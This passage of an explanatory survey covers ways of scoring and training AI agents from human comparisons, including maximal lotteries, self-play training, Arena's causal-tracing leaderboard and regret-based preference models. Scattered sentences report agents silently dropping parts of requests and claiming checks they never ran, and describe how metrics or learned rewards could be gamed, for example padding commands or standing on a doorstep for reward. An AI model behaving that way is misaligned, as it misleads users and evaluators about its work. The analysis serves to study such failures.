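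Maximal lotteries avoid two weaknesses of the Bradley–Terry fit. Asking about one pair more often makes that pair's percentage more precise but doesn't favour either option. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) explains that copies of an option share the original's probability, so adding them doesn't change the probabilities of the other options.

Other options can still affect the result when there is a cycle. If F and M were the only recordings, the lottery would never choose M, but adding S raises M's probability to 20%. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives a similar example, in which adding a third option raises a losing option's probability from 0 to one third. Maura-Rivero and colleagues found that adding an option did not change the outcome in their test, but one colour beat both of the others, so there was no cycle.

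Strangely, an option can also become more likely when it loses support, because each option's probability depends on the margin between the other two. Suppose that 10 of the 40 judges who rank the recordings F, M, S move M to last place. M now beats S by only 65 to 35, and the lottery becomes 37.5% F, 25% M and 37.5% S, so the robot drives like M more often than before.

### Training an agent against itself

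A robot has too many possible trajectories to list them all and solve the equations for the lottery. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) approximate the lottery by training an agent on its wins against its own recent behaviour, a method they call self-play preference optimisation (SPO).

1. The current agent produces several trajectories.
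2. A judge, or a model that stands in for one, compares them with each other.
3. Each trajectory's reward is its share of wins (rescaled to run from −1 to 1).
4. The program divides this reward equally among the trajectory's steps, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the agent.
5. The updated agent produces new trajectories, and the process repeats.

In practice, the program keeps a queue of recent trajectories, typically 10 to 100, and compares each new one with all of them.

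Suppose the delivery robot drives like M on almost every trip. F then wins 65% of its comparisons and S wins 25%, so training pushes the robot towards F. Once it mostly drives like F, S wins 60% and training pushes it towards S. Once it mostly drives like S, M wins 75% and training pushes it back towards M. All three win half their comparisons only when the robot drives like F on 50% of trips, M on 20% and S on 30%. Training then doesn't push it in any direction.

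The agent may therefore circle the lottery without settling on it. Swamy and colleagues' main theorem is about the average of all the policies the agent had during training. To use that average, a designer would save those policies and pick one at random for each attempt. The average approaches the lottery as training continues, and faster if one policy clearly beats all others. But the practical version of SPO returns only the policy that does best on validation data, which could lose the lottery's mixture of behaviours.

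Earlier methods trained two agents against each other, which is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that training one agent is enough, because both agents would choose from the same policies and one's win would be the other's loss. Two identical copies would therefore receive identical rewards and make identical updates.

#### Experiments with programmed judges

All the judges in Swamy and colleagues' experiments were programs. In the simplest test, the researchers combined three groups in various proportions so that their pooled preferences over three options formed a cycle. The exact lottery was easy to calculate, and over 50 million training steps, SPO's average choices matched it almost exactly. An agent trained on a reward model, by contrast, usually ended up choosing one option every time.

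In theory, a reward model refitted often enough to comparisons of the agent's current behaviour should act much like SPO, because its scores would also change as the agent changes. But training became unstable when the researchers refitted the model more often.

Another experiment used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Its comparison rule favoured the trajectory that finished in a direction somewhat ahead of the other's, going round the circle. The rule also rewarded distance from the start, up to a radius of 10. An ideal agent would finish in all directions equally often. During training, the agent's finishing point moved round full circles at about the right distance. This matches the theorem about averages, but it doesn't show that any single saved policy would choose its direction at random.

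In other experiments, the preferences had no cycles. When the trajectory with the higher true reward always won, SPO learned at least as well as the reward-model method, although these conditions should suit a reward model perfectly. When the program flipped some answers at random, SPO did about as well as the reward-model method on some tasks but noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out such errors over many comparisons, while SPO passes each one straight to the agent.

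SPO had a clearer advantage when the judge preferred high reward overall but limited reward in the last quarter of the trajectory. Agents trained with the reward model often failed to learn this, because the model scored each step without regard to earlier steps. This is a weakness of step-by-step rewards, since a single score for the whole trajectory could represent the same preference.

### Nash learning from human feedback

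*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to language models. The method first trains a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the share of people who would prefer the first. Unlike a reward model, a preference model can represent cyclic preferences. The method then trains the language model towards a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this target is a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent choose at random and training applies no penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

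With such a penalty, Munos and colleagues can make the final policy approach the equilibrium, so they don't need to store old policies. They do this by having the agent compete against a blend of its current and starting policies. Their guarantee applies to a simplified setting without neural networks. In a test on summarising text, with another language model as the judge, the best version won 60% of its comparisons with a conventionally trained model. They say the experiment was not meant to show that their method is better, partly because the two approaches learned from different kinds of model.

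Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small language model to name a favourite colour, using simulated votes that formed a cycle. With SPO, the model named each of three colours about a third of the time. With the standard method, it always named the same colour, and which colour that was depended on chance.

#### Cycles without disagreement

Munos and colleagues illustrate cycles with three dice. Die A has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7, with each number equally likely. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 5 cases out of 9.

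The same numbers can represent three people's opinions. The first person gives A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 3, the second gives them 4, 6 and 5, and the third gives them 9, 8 and 7. Each person has a consistent ranking, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

These versions of the example have different implications for training because the people really disagree, whereas everyone agrees that higher numbers on the dice are better. The cycle among the dice appears only because the results vary and we count wins without regard to their size. All three dice average 5, so an agent that maximised expected return would be indifferent between them. A cycle among agents therefore does not prove that their trajectories lack a common score.

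Counting wins can also favour reckless behaviour. The agent described earlier beats its rival in 60% of attempts and crashes in the rest. A maximal lottery would always choose that agent, whereas a score that rated crashes far below ordinary deliveries would favour the steadier rival. Munos and colleagues show that if the agent can't freely choose among behaviours, winning comparisons and maximising expected score can conflict even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right.

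### Separating the ranking from the cycle

A designer can still make partial use of scores. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) splits the log-odds of each comparison into a part that comes from differences between scores and a cyclic part. This split is unique when the model covers every pair. With three options, the cyclic part is the average of the log-odds around the loop.

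| Pair | Log-odds | Part from scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| F over M | 0.62 | −0.09 | 0.71 |
| M over S | 1.10 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| S over F | 0.41 | −0.30 | 0.71 |

The scores put M slightly above F and both above S, but the cyclic part is large enough to reverse two of these contests. According to *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026), a cyclic part produces an actual cycle only when it outweighs the part from scores. If the cyclic part were 0.2 here, the majorities would form an ordinary ranking of F, then M, then S, which still differs from the ranking the scores give.

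*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural preference model with both transitive and cyclic parts, which gives each response a score and a position. In the simplest version, the position is a point on a circle. A response has an advantage over responses less than half a turn to one side of it and a disadvantage against those on the other side. The model adds this advantage or disadvantage to the difference in scores.

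An earlier model used positions alone. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of dimensions, there are cycles that such a model can't represent together with a response that beats every member. Adding a score solves this, because a high enough score outweighs any position. They tested this with sets of four responses, three in a cycle and one that beat them all. The new model found the dominant response sooner than a four-dimensional version of the old one and ended up more accurate. A two-dimensional version of the old model never captured the cycle.

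The improvement was smaller on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that mostly asks a model to pick the best of four responses. Accuracy rose from 56.4% for the best older method to 57.6% with one language model, and from 70.1% to 71.0% with a larger one. Since the benchmark has right answers, these gains aren't evidence that the model captured real cycles. The separation into ranking and cyclic parts was also imperfect. It requires the positions to average zero, but in one trained model they averaged 0.13 and −0.51, so the cyclic part may include some of the ranking.

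### The supply of comparisons

Self-play uses far more comparisons than people could easily provide. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments with ordinary rewards, SPO used about a million comparisons and the reward-model method used 2.5 million, though the researchers did not try to limit the number for either. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, had trained simulated robots with about 700 human comparisons. At four seconds each, a million comparisons would take one person over 1,100 hours, and whole trajectories take longer to judge than short clips.

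The comparisons must also be recent, because each reward is a share of wins against the agent's current behaviour. Swamy and colleagues suggest pausing training while people judge a batch of pairs. Another solution is to train a preference model on human answers and use it to compare new trajectories. But the agent could then learn to exploit the preference model's errors, much as it can exploit a reward model's.

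Tournaments reduce the number of comparisons. A knockout among 16 trajectories takes 15 comparisons, plus any needed for seeding, while comparing every pair takes 120. *ArenaRL* (2026) trains agents that use software tools by comparing pairs of their trajectories, including the intermediate steps. *ArenaFlow* (2026) holds a knockout tournament among trajectories produced for the same request. The best trajectory receives a reward of 1, the worst receives 0 and the others receive evenly spaced rewards in between.

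But a tournament must produce a ranking even if the preferences form a cycle, and then the draw alone decides which recording gets the highest reward. If F meets M first, F wins and then loses to S. If M meets S first, M wins and then loses to F. If S meets F first, S wins and then loses to M.

### Whether an agent should randomise

A robot that follows the lottery drives fast on half its trips, slowly on 30% and at medium speed on the rest, so people who share the pavement with it can't predict its speed on a given trip. If every judge prefers M to S, the lottery gives S no probability, because M would do better than S against any lottery that included S. This doesn't rule out a dangerous behaviour if even a few judges like it.

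The lottery is unpredictable, but it is guaranteed to win at least half of its comparisons with any rival, on average. A robot that always drove like M would lose to F by 65 to 35. The guarantee matters to a company whose customers can switch to a competitor, but it matters less to a council that has to choose one standard for its pavements, because the robot has no rival there.

The lottery also protects minorities less than its randomness suggests. With only two options, it always chooses the one the majority prefers, even if the split is 51 to 49, just as the standard method does. Small changes in preferences can also have large effects in the delivery example. If 51% of people preferred S to F, the lottery would choose S 37% of the time. If 49% did, F would beat both other recordings, so the lottery would never choose S. A penalty for straying from a reference policy makes such changes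 more gradual.

*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) criticises the same feature for a different reason. Its aim is that as people are offered more responses to choose from, they become increasingly likely to find one they like at least as much as any rival. Sampling several responses from a Nash policy doesn't achieve this. For instance, when there is a Condorcet winner, all the samples are the same.

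A designer can also use the lottery without picking a winner at random. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) treats every agent with a positive probability in the lottery as a joint winner for a given task or group of users. Someone can then choose among the winners on other grounds, such as cost. This works for selecting finished agents, but it doesn't provide a reward for training one.

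The value of this approach depends on how often real people's answers form cycles, which these experiments don't measure. Swamy and colleagues programmed their cycles, Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated their voters, and Huang and colleagues arranged existing ratings of responses into loops. If the majorities among real judges seldom form a cycle, a maximal lottery will nearly always pick the Condorcet winner. A designer could then get the same top choice from the Copeland rule, and the agent would not need to randomise.

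## The view that long agent sessions should be measured singly, not compared

The first four views differ on how to use the answers to pairwise questions, but all of them depend on people being able to answer. People usually can when the questions are about two-second clips of a robot. But to compare two agents that each worked on someone's computer all afternoon, a judge would have to follow two long recordings, remember both and decide which of many differences matter. The fifth view is that people should check what happened in each session separately, and the designer should then compare the agents statistically.

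For the benchmark in *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators went through recordings of agents using desktop computers. For every step, they noted which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was achievable, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Each task took an annotator between 5 and 20 hours. A second person labelled the same recordings independently, and the two agreed closely, scoring between 0.85 and 0.99 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues' judges, who compared pairs of repair plans, had reached only 0.15. But the two studies used different people and material, and Wang and colleagues' annotators made no comparisons. Their work shows that people can label one long recording reliably, but not that they would be less reliable when comparing two. Agreement was also lowest on the questions that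 required the most judgement, such as whether a subgoal was achievable.

### Why Arena stopped asking for votes on agents

Arena, a company that publishes rankings of AI models, built its reputation on pairwise votes. According to its *FAQ*, a user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one; a Bradley–Terry fit then turns the votes into ratings. An earlier project called Agent Arena, mentioned in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024), extended this fit to rank models, tools and frameworks together. In June 2026, Arena launched a new ranking, also called Agent Arena, that uses no pairwise votes.

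Users of Agent Arena give real work to one agent and stay with it. In one week, Arena counted 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions, with an average of about 16.5 tool calls per session (a tool call is an action such as running a command or searching the web). In one far longer session, a user spent 162 turns on the autopilot of an underwater vehicle while the agent made 494 tool calls. To compare two agents on that job, the user would have had to supervise both. The two sessions would also have diverged, because users react to what the agent does. Arena found that half of users took back some control over the work after the first reply.

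Arena said it made the change because it wanted an evaluation that could keep up as agents' tasks become longer and more varied. It did not test whether measuring sessions singly gives more dependable results than votes. Collecting votes on agents is still feasible. *Computer Agent Arena*, for example, collected 2,201.

### Causal tracing

Arena calls its new method causal tracing. It works as follows.

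1. Arena treats an agent as a set of components. These include the orchestrator (the main language model, which decides which tools to call), any helper models, the tools and the surrounding software.
2. For each session, it picks the components at random and doesn't tell the user which ones it picked.
3. It records several outcomes of the session, which it calls signals.
4. For each option, such as a particular orchestrator, it estimates a treatment effect on each signal. This is the average outcome with that option minus the average under a baseline, normally one in which every option is equally likely.
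5. It averages the effects across the signals.

Random assignment matters because users who chose their own model might give the hardest work to the strongest one, making it look worse than it is. Arena has ranked only orchestrators, so the method has not yet separated a model's contribution from that of its tools.

Some models receive more sessions than others. For example, Arena might send 60% of 1,000 one-task sessions to model A and 20% each to B and C. Each session therefore has a weight equal to the chance of picking its model under the baseline, divided by the actual chance.

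| Model | Sessions | Tasks approved | Weight of each session | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 50% | 0.56 | −15 points |
| B | 200 | 80% | 1.67 | +15 points |
| C | 200 | 65% | 1.67 | 0 |

Users approved 59% of all the tasks, but this figure is low mainly because A handled most of them. Weighting the three models equally raises the average to 65%. Without the weights, C would appear to be 6 points better than average. C's approval rate is also subject to chance, since with 200 sessions its 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points either way.

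If a fourth model joins and users approve 85% of its work, the average rises to 70% and each of the other models' scores falls by 5 points. Arena (2026) warns users that scores and rankings can shift in this way. But under the June formula, adding a model lowers every existing score equally, so it can't by itself reverse the order of two existing models. Under Bradley–Terry, by contrast, adding the slow recording S was enough to put M above F.

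### The signals and how they changed

On the first leaderboard, the effects for 18 models ranged from +10.7% to −25.1%. Each effect was the average of five signals, which Arena defined as follows.

| Signal | How Arena scored it in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final press of "approve" or "disapprove" for the task |
| Praise vs. complaint | A success if the user's explicit praise outnumbers explicit complaints |
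| Steerability | After the user corrects the agent, a success if the user accepts the fix and a failure if the user rejects it or gives up |
| Bash recovery | The number of further commands the agent needs, after causing an error on the command line, before one runs without error (with a penalty for giving up) |
| Tool hallucination | A failure if the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist |

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a serious flaw in two of these definitions. Steerability covered only what happened after a correction, so each mistake gave a model another chance to pass, and a model that needed no corrections gained nothing. Since 30 September, Arena has scored every turn it can judge. Bash recovery likewise ignored sessions without errors. An agent that made 20 errors in 100 commands and fixed each one immediately would beat an agent that made a single error and needed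 three attempts to fix it. Since 12 October, Arena has instead counted failures per command, using a language model to decide which failures were the agent's fault. It now calls the signal Bash Reliability.

Random assignment could not prevent this problem. It makes the sessions that different models receive comparable, but each model's behaviour then determined which of its sessions counted.

As of its 18 November update, Arena averaged four signals with equal weight: Task Completion (the new name for confirmed success), praise vs. complaint, steerability and Bash Reliability. It no longer counted tool hallucination. The scale also changed, with a top score of +12.19% in August (Arena, 2026) and 1,487 points on 22 November (Arena, *Coding Index*, 2026). The new scores look like chess ratings, but Arena still describes them as causal effects relative to an average model.

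### What an ordering leaves out

There is also a theoretical argument against relying on comparisons alone, which applies even when judging is easy. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, point out that an ordering doesn't show how much better one option is than another. When the agent can't tell in advance which strategy a task requires, a strategy that does well on average but is never the best can therefore lose. The earlier examples of this problem involved people who wanted different things, but this one can arise with a single judge who never makes a mistake, because the "voters" are tasks and the "candidates" are the agent's strategies.

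Their example has three tasks and three strategies. For the delivery robot, the tasks could be two trips along quiet streets and one through a crowd, and the robot can't know beforehand which kind it faces. The table shows each strategy's value on each trip, with the example's two adjustable numbers set to 0.1 and 0.5.

| Strategy | Quiet trip | Quiet trip | Crowded trip | Total value | Comparisons won (of 6) |
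|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Medium | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |
| Slow | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |

Medium has the highest total, but fast wins the most comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks fast first. Switching to the Copeland rule or a maximal lottery wouldn't change this, because fast beats each of the others on two trips out of three.

Now suppose that medium is worth only 0.6 on the quiet trips and 0.1 on the crowded one. Its total falls to 1.3, and fast becomes the best choice. Every comparison still has the same result, so no method that uses only the comparisons can choose correctly in both cases.

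Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove that the loss can grow with the number of strategies, m. For any method of training on error-free comparisons, there is some goal for which the best possible agent outperforms the trained one by a factor of order √m. This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't show how often real goals come close to it.

#### Can noise supply the missing sizes?

One reply is that real judges make informative mistakes. If judges err exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, enough answers would reveal how large the gaps between options are.

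Zhao, Dai and Awasthi respond that this assumption is largely impossible to verify. A judge may choose a slightly quicker trip over a slower one just as consistently as a safe trip over a collision. They also prove that the worst-case loss is even larger, of order m, when judges choose each option with a probability equal to its value divided by the sum of the two values. Multiplying both values by ten leaves this probability unchanged, so nobody can tell from the answers that a crowded trip matters ten times as much as a quiet one.

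#### Adding a few marks

The same paper suggests two remedies. One is to have judges declare a tie unless one option is much better. In the table, medium would then tie with fast on the quiet trips and beat it on the crowded one. If each tie counts as half a win, medium would have 4 wins and fast 3. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi expect this to work only for a narrow set of problems, such as those where success is all or nothing.

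They think it is more promising to collect a small amount of information about size, for example by flagging especially bad results or asking how strong a preference is. They cite a theorem from voting theory showing that the loss can be kept within a constant factor with a number of such questions that grows only as the square of log m. The study of Chinese paintings described earlier also used marks to set the scale and comparisons to determine the order. The argument from missing sizes therefore supports adding some marks to comparisons, but only weakly supports abandoning comparisons.

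Evidence that the problem occurs in practice is limited. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and generated two correct answers to each, one of which included backtracking (going back to revise earlier steps). A language model standing in for a human judge preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. The researchers argue that backtracking resembles the medium strategy, since it is a slight disadvantage on easy questions and prevents errors on hard ones. But because both answers were always correct, the experiment left out the cases in which backtracking would have prevented an error. Preferring the shorter of two correct answers is reasonable, and the study did not test whether training a model on these preferences would make it worse.

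Arena's method avoids the problem only partly, because users can either approve or disapprove, with nothing in between. If users approve any trip worth at least 0.5, medium gets three approvals and fast gets two. If the threshold is 0.95, medium gets none. A disapproval also counts the same whether the agent misnamed a file or deleted it.

### Problems with measuring sessions singly

Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that marks are harder to give consistently than comparisons. People also use the same scale differently. Random assignment removes much of this problem from a ranking because each model gets a similar mix of lenient and strict users, so their differences add noise but don't favour any model. But if users become more demanding over time, one model's approval rate in June isn't comparable with another's in November. Arena reduces this effect by giving recent sessions more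 weight.

Selection is a bigger problem, because the people who press a button or offer praise may not be typical. Suppose two models each satisfy 70 of 100 users. With the first, a tenth of the satisfied users and a tenth of the dissatisfied users press a button, giving 7 approvals and 3 disapprovals, or 70% success. The second model's failures are more irritating, so a fifth of its dissatisfied users respond. It gets 7 approvals and 6 disapprovals, or 54% success, although it satisfied just as many people.

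Arena also reports that users stay longer with some models. Those models handle more tasks late in a session, which cost more because the agent must reread a longer history, so Arena measures costs over at most the first three tasks. Arena may also switch models during a session when a response is likely to fail. Unless it counts such sessions against the original model, switching would make the models that fail most often look better than they are.

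A user's approval can also be mistaken. Arena reported that when a request had several explicit parts, agents silently dropped one 8% of the time. A user who doesn't notice may still press "approve". In October 2026, Arena introduced a separate index of such failures and found that even leading models sometimes claimed to have made checks that they never performed (Arena, 2026). Someone can check for such failures by comparing the agent's claims with its actions in a recording of a single session, but not by counting approvals alone.

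#### The choice of weights

Averaging four signals equally looks neutral, but it is a decision about what matters. The November coding scores show how much depends on it.

| Model | Coding Index | Task Completion only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | 1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | 1,334 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1,329 | 1,346 |

In Arena's index, Fable leads Opus by 107 points overall but by only 4 on Task Completion, where Sonnet comes first. Someone who cares only about finished work could reasonably regard the three models as equal. Even when signals have equal weights, one signal can largely determine the ranking if models differ by 30 points on it and by only 3 on the others.

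The mix of tasks also adds a hidden weight to the overall ranking. In August, Arena ranked Claude Opus 4.7 (High) eighth overall but third for chat. Pairwise votes have hidden weights too, since each voter decides privately how to balance speed, accuracy and manners. Arena's weights are at least public, so readers can disagree with them.

### A ranking method, not a training reward

Arena designed causal tracing to rank agents, and nobody has shown that it works as a reward for training them. It gives each model a single treatment effect, just as RoboArena gives each robot policy a single rating, so it doesn't show which sessions or steps were good.

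A designer could use the signals from each session as rewards instead, but this would lose the averaging that makes the ranking robust. Each trajectory would be marked by one user, so a strict user's disapproval would look the same as a bad result. Some signals would also be easy to exploit. An agent that failed 2 of 10 commands could cut its failure rate from 20% to 5% by running 30 more harmless commands that achieve nothing, and an agent rewarded for praise could learn to ask for it.

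Arena has used other sources of reward in its own training experiments. In October 2026, it reported training image generators on 5 million pairwise votes combined with rewards based on written criteria. In November, it reported training with a reward model that has computer-using agents try out the applications being judged.

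## What people judge when they compare two trajectories

Every scoring method so far assumes something about what a judge's answer means. Someone who prefers one clip to another may mean that better things happened in it, that the agent made better decisions, or that the agent ended up in a better position. The usual fitting procedure assumes the first meaning. If judges mean something else, the reward model will learn something other than a reward, even if the judges are careful and all agree.

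### Three candidates

The value of a situation s, written V(s), is the average return that the best possible policy would collect from s onward. Q(s, a) is the average return if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows that policy. There are three main candidates for what judges assess.

- **Return** is the sum of the rewards in the clip.
- **Regret** is the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the clip's steps, or how much the agent's decisions cost compared with the best ones.
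- **Change in expected return** is the return plus V(end) − V(start), so it also counts how much the agent's prospects improved.

Each can serve as the score in the Bradley–Terry formula, with a minus sign in front of regret because less is better.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed the regret model and illustrated it with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe and drives towards the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a crash is likely at the start, but the car escapes with a scrape. Suppose that a scrape loses 5 points, and that the first car ends so close to the wall that even the best driver would lose 50.

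| | Car heading for the wall | Car escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 0 | −5 |
| Return | 0 | −5 |
| Value at the end | −50 | 0 |
| Regret | 50 | 0 |
| Change in expected return | −50 | 0 |

If judges go by return, more than 99% of the time they will choose the car that is about to crash, but if they go by either of the other two, they will almost always choose the car that escaped.

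Regret and change in expected return agree here because each action has only one possible outcome. Q(s, a) is therefore the step's reward plus the value of the next situation. Summing over the clip cancels the values in the middle, so regret is the change in expected return with its sign reversed.

The two differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a delivery robot can wait at a road, which earns nothing, or dash across, which gains 9 points half the time and loses 10 the other half. Dashing loses half a point on average, so waiting is the better decision.

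| Clip | Return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful dash | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed dash | −10 | −10 | 0.5 |

People who judge outcomes prefer the lucky dash to waiting, while people who judge decisions prefer waiting. If a successful dash gained 11 points instead of 9, dashing would become the better choice. Error-free answers about outcomes would stay the same, because they show which outcome is better but not by how much, a problem that Zhao, Dai and Awasthi described. Answers based on regret would reverse, and Knox and colleagues prove that enough of these answers always identify the best behaviour. But people can give them only if they have already worked out the odds.

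### Which model fits people's answers

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants first learned to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed people who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

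The table shows each model's average loss on comparisons not used to set its scale. The last column converts that loss into the probability the model typically gave to the answer a person chose.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret predicted people's answers better than return did, though neither model predicted individual answers well. Among pairs with the same difference in return, people still tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects improved more (a rank correlation of at least 0.3), which return alone can't explain.

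The study can't separate regret from change in expected return, because no move on the map involved chance. The participants were also applying a goal that the researchers had just taught them, and people may turn goals of their own into answers differently.

The choice of model mattered most when there were few comparisons. With about 180 or more, both models led to near-optimal driving. With 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The test favored the return model, since the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs purely to help it. Without that batch, the return model produced driving worse than random.

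### Mistaking regret for reward

Most systems nevertheless fit rewards as if people compared trajectories by return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people's answers are based on regret, the numbers this procedure assigns to the steps are estimates of the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The designer then trains the agent on these numbers as if they were rewards.

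If the estimates are exact, this is harmless. An agent can earn at most zero, which it does by always choosing a best action, so the best behaviour is the same as under the true reward. Learning may even be faster, because the agent is penalised immediately for each mistake. The researchers suggest this could explain why the return model works well in practice despite describing people poorly.

The danger comes from errors in the zero point, which comparisons of equally long clips can't reveal because they show only differences between scores. If the best action in every situation scores +0.1, a delivery robot can collect points forever by driving round the block. If it scores −0.1, the robot may prefer a quick failure to a long successful trip.

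Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small grids with simulated answers. They compared an agent that treated the learned numbers as rewards with one that took the highest-scoring action in each situation. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which agent would do better by checking whether the most rewarding loop on the grid had a positive or negative total.

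Treating a finished attempt as continuing with steps worth zero, and including such steps in the clips, partly fixes the problem. In the experiments, this moved the best action's score closer to zero, but not all the way. Giving every attempt the same length also helps, since the error then adds the same total to all of them. For a chatbot, training usually treats a whole response as one step, so the agent should choose the highest-scoring response whether the score is a reward or an advantage. The distinction matters when a designer wants the chatbot to plan over several turns.

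#### When the error is severe

Mistaking prospects for reward can also do harm, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* with an example of three situations. In a delivery version of their example, the robot spends 98 steps fetching a parcel, for 0 points each. It then spends one step on the customer's doorstep, where it loses 1 point for blocking the way, and one step making the delivery, which earns 20 points. It averages 0.19 points per step.

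Judges will like clips that end on the doorstep, because a delivery usually follows. Suppose the reward model therefore gives the doorstep +1. The robot can then earn 1 point per step by standing there, but only 0.21 by making deliveries. Standing there has a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst possible result. The researchers prove that in their example even a slight mixture of value and reward has this effect if the final goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again.

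The two results differ partly because the two reward models can represent different things. The advantage depends on both the situation and the action, so it can credit the robot for reaching the doorstep and penalise it for staying there. The reward in Marklund and colleagues' example depends only on the situation, so a robot that stands still earns the same credit again and again.

Comparing whole trajectories reduces the ambiguity. If two trajectories start in the same place, run to the end and involve no chance, all three candidates rank them in the same order. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates comparisons of whole trajectories for this reason, but notes that this makes it harder to learn which steps mattered.

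### Training a policy directly from regret

If people judge by regret, a designer may not need a reward model at all. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent receives a bonus for keeping its choices random. The best policy π then satisfies

A(s, a) = α log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in situation s, and α sets the size of the bonus. The advantage is the negative of regret, so this expression can replace it in the regret model. If we ignore discounting and set α to 1, the result is

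P(A over B) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)),

where π(A) is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in clip A.

Suppose each clip has two steps. The current policy would choose A's actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and B's with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8. The products are 0.2 and 0.4, so the predicted chance of preferring A is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one third. If the judge prefers A, training makes A's actions more likely relative to B's. Using probabilities also removes the problem of the zero point, because the probabilities of all the actions in a situation must add up to one.

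The method finds the best policy if it has unlimited answers that follow the regret model. When there are few answers, many policies fit them equally well, including some that favour actions missing from the recordings. Hejna and colleagues therefore add a term that favours recorded actions.

They tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using answers that a program calculated from regret. When each clip appeared in only one comparison, the method did better on five of the six tasks than one that first learns a reward. With camera images as input, it trained 1.6 times as fast and used less than a quarter as many parameters, though its advantage in success rate mostly disappeared when comparisons were sparse. These tests show that the method works when answers follow the regret model, but they don't test whether people's answers do.

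Hejna and colleagues also used human comparisons from an earlier project on simulated walking and hopping, with 100 or 500 comparisons per task. The table shows their method's scores alongside those of two methods that learn a reward.

| Task and recordings | Standard reward model | Transformer reward model | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, some expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
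| Walker, from an agent's training | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, some expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, from an agent's training | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

The method was clearly best on one task and clearly worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the answers for the second task did not follow the regret model, because one person gave them all using rules planned in advance. The test is also indirect, because the researchers first trained a model to imitate the human answers and then used it to label many more pairs.

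### Making judges follow the model

A designer can try to get people to compare trajectories the way the preference model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), participants learned a version of the van game and then compared clips under different conditions.

In the first experiment, people saw each clip's return or regret but weren't told to use it. In the second, people learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised on 12 pairs, with feedback on at least half. The researchers called return the "score so far" and taught regret as the "biggest possible final score", which ranks two clips in the same order as regret when they start in the same place. In a variant, people trained on the van game but compared clips from a new game about a spaceship.

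The third experiment changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To get people to judge by return, the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to get them to judge by regret, they asked which reflected "better decision-making". They repeated this in a game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place. There, to get people to judge by change in expected return, they asked which path people would "prefer to start with".

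The table shows how often people's answers matched the target model's choice.

| Intervention (people per group) | Target | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity on screen (39–43) | Return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
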